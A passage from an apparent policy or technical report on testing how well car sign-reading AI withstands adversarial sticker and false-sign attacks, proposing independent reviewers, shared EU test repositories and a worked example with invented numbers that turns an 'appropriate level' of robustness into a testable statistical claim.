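Who reviews the safety argument also matters. Schnitzer and colleagues do not list security expertise among the qualifications for approving it, although the likelihood of an attack is mainly a security question. They also do not require independent reviewers, though they suggest them for the choice of model design, which is less contentious.

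At least one reviewer should know how to attack a perception system, and at least one should not depend on the project meeting its launch date. The approval authority or its technical service should then read the safety argument as part of the evidence. A few days of trying simple attacks would also help. If any work, the team should reconsider what it has called negligible, though failed attacks don't prove the argument. The approval should lapse when the system's use changes or when someone publishes a relevant attack.

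### Shared tests and how to keep them current

Teams would make fewer such decisions alone if their industry had common tests. Tamponi and colleagues propose a layered system. General standards would define terms and principles for all AI systems. Standards for each field would list the relevant disturbances, explain their causes and suggest countermeasures. A shared repository would link these risks to current test methods, metrics, benchmarks and regulatory sandboxes, and describe their limitations.

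The European standards bodies would maintain the repository. Companies could suggest methods and share experience, but their suggestions would be informal advice until the standards bodies adopted them. For systems that read traffic signs, the general standard might require a threat model, the road standard might list stickers, posters, shadows and projected signs, and the repository might contain the most effective known examples of each. The OECD already has a catalogue of tools and metrics, but Tamponi and colleagues consider it out of date and not suited to specific contexts.

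Companies can train their systems to pass a fixed test, as in the earlier example of a network that resists only the official sticker pattern. Testers can make this harder by publishing the method but creating new patterns for each test. Suppose a system copes with all the old patterns but fails against 20% of new ones. Its chance of withstanding 20 randomly chosen new patterns is about 1% (0.8²⁰). Because the patterns are new, a company cannot check beforehand whether the test is fair, but testers could release them afterwards so that the company can challenge the verdict.

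Another objection is that attacks change faster than standards. Tamponi and colleagues note that even benchmarks can become obsolete within months. Their repository would help, but only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. A cautious company might therefore keep using the standard's old test even when the repository lists a much stronger one. To prevent this, a standard could require each test to use the strongest relevant attacks in the repository that day. Lawyers would have to check whether a harmonised standard may depend on a list that changes without a new vote.

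The repository would also depend on companies sharing their failures, and many would probably be reluctant, given the secrecy around the Confiance.ai results. Working attack patterns could help attackers as well as testers, so the standards bodies would probably have to restrict access to some of them.

### From an "appropriate level" to a testable claim

The following example shows how these steps fit together for the car whose cruise control follows speed-limit signs. All numbers in the example are invented.

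| Step | Choice in the example | What remains judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | An altered sign makes the car drive more than 10 km/h above the real limit | The 10 km/h |
| Attacker | Can rent the same model, but has no access to its software; covers up to 10% of a sign with stickers and leaves it legible to people | How skilled and persistent an attacker to assume |
| Operating domain | Towns and country roads in Germany, by day, dry or in light rain | Whether to test night driving separately |
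| Metric | Share of passes in which the harm occurs, for each of the most effective patterns | Little, once the harm is defined |
| Threshold | Less than 1% of passes | The estimates behind it |
| Test | 20 working days to search for patterns, then 299 passes on a track with each of the best three | The length of the search |
| Residual risk | Larger stickers, false signs, night driving and patterns that the testers did not find | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
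| Monitoring | Comparison of readings from many cars at the same sign | How many errors should trigger an investigation |

The metric is based on the car's behavior rather than the network's output. It is calculated separately for each of the most effective attack patterns, because an average over all patterns would include the many that a real attacker would discard. The testers remove the sign's speed limit from the car's map, since an attacker could target a new roadworks sign that isn't on any map yet.

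The threshold needs a reason. The company could start from the number of injuries it would tolerate:

injury crashes per year = (passes of altered signs) × (share in which the car speeds up) × (chance of an injury crash each time)

Suppose attackers alter 20 signs a year, each stays in place for 10 days, and 50 cars of this model pass it each day. That makes 10,000 passes a year. At a failure rate of 1%, 100 of those passes would result in a speed increase. If one in 1,000 speed increases leads to an injury crash, there would be one such crash every ten years. The company decides that it can tolerate no more than this.

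The calculation makes the assumptions visible, but they are still unreliable because nobody knows how many signs attackers will alter. With 200 signs a year instead of 20, the same tolerance would require a failure rate of 0.1%. The company could avoid this guess by comparing the car with people, in line with the UN benchmark of a competent human driver. It would show the altered signs to drivers in a simulator and require the car to make the error no more often than they do. Someone would still have to decide whether matching human drivers is good enough.

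The number of passes follows from the threshold, as in the earlier calculation with 3,000 trials. With 299 independent passes and no failures, the company can claim a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. To allow one failure, it needs 473 passes. By comparison, the EU's sign test for speed assistance requires at least three different signs. The testers should vary the light, the speed and the car's position in its lane, because repeating a pass under the same conditions adds little information.

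Suppose the car speeds up in 12 of the 299 passes with one pattern, a rate of 4%. Instead of retraining the network, the company could add the driver confirmation suggested earlier for increases of more than 10 km/h that the map does not support. The testers would then have to search for patterns again, because an attacker who knows the new rule could try to cause two smaller errors in a row. They would also need a trial with ordinary drivers, some of whom may confirm the wrong limit without looking at the sign.

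If the car passes the test, the company can make this claim: "For each of the three most effective sticker patterns that our testers found in 20 working days without access to the car's software, the car drives more than 10 km/h above the limit in less than 1% of passes, with 95% confidence. This applies by day, in dry weather or light rain, in towns and on country roads in Germany." A critic can dispute the 20 days or the size of the stickers, and another laboratory can repeat the test.

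The claim doesn't cover false signs, which need a separate claim because they have worked better as attacks on production cars than attempts to hide real signs. Even at the permitted limit of 1%, the car would wrongly speed up 100 times a year under the assumptions above. A named person at the company should accept this risk in writing, and an independent assessor should review the reasons for accepting it.

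After the launch, the company compares readings from different cars. If three cars read the same sign differently from the map within a week, the company saves the images and asks the road authority to inspect the sign. Over time, these inspections would replace the guess of 20 altered signs a year with a count, although some attacks would still go undetected. The company repeats the test when it changes the network, the camera or the confirmation rule, and when researchers publish an attack that the assumed attacker could carry out. If the car fails, the company can limit the function to displaying the speed limit until it fixes the problem.
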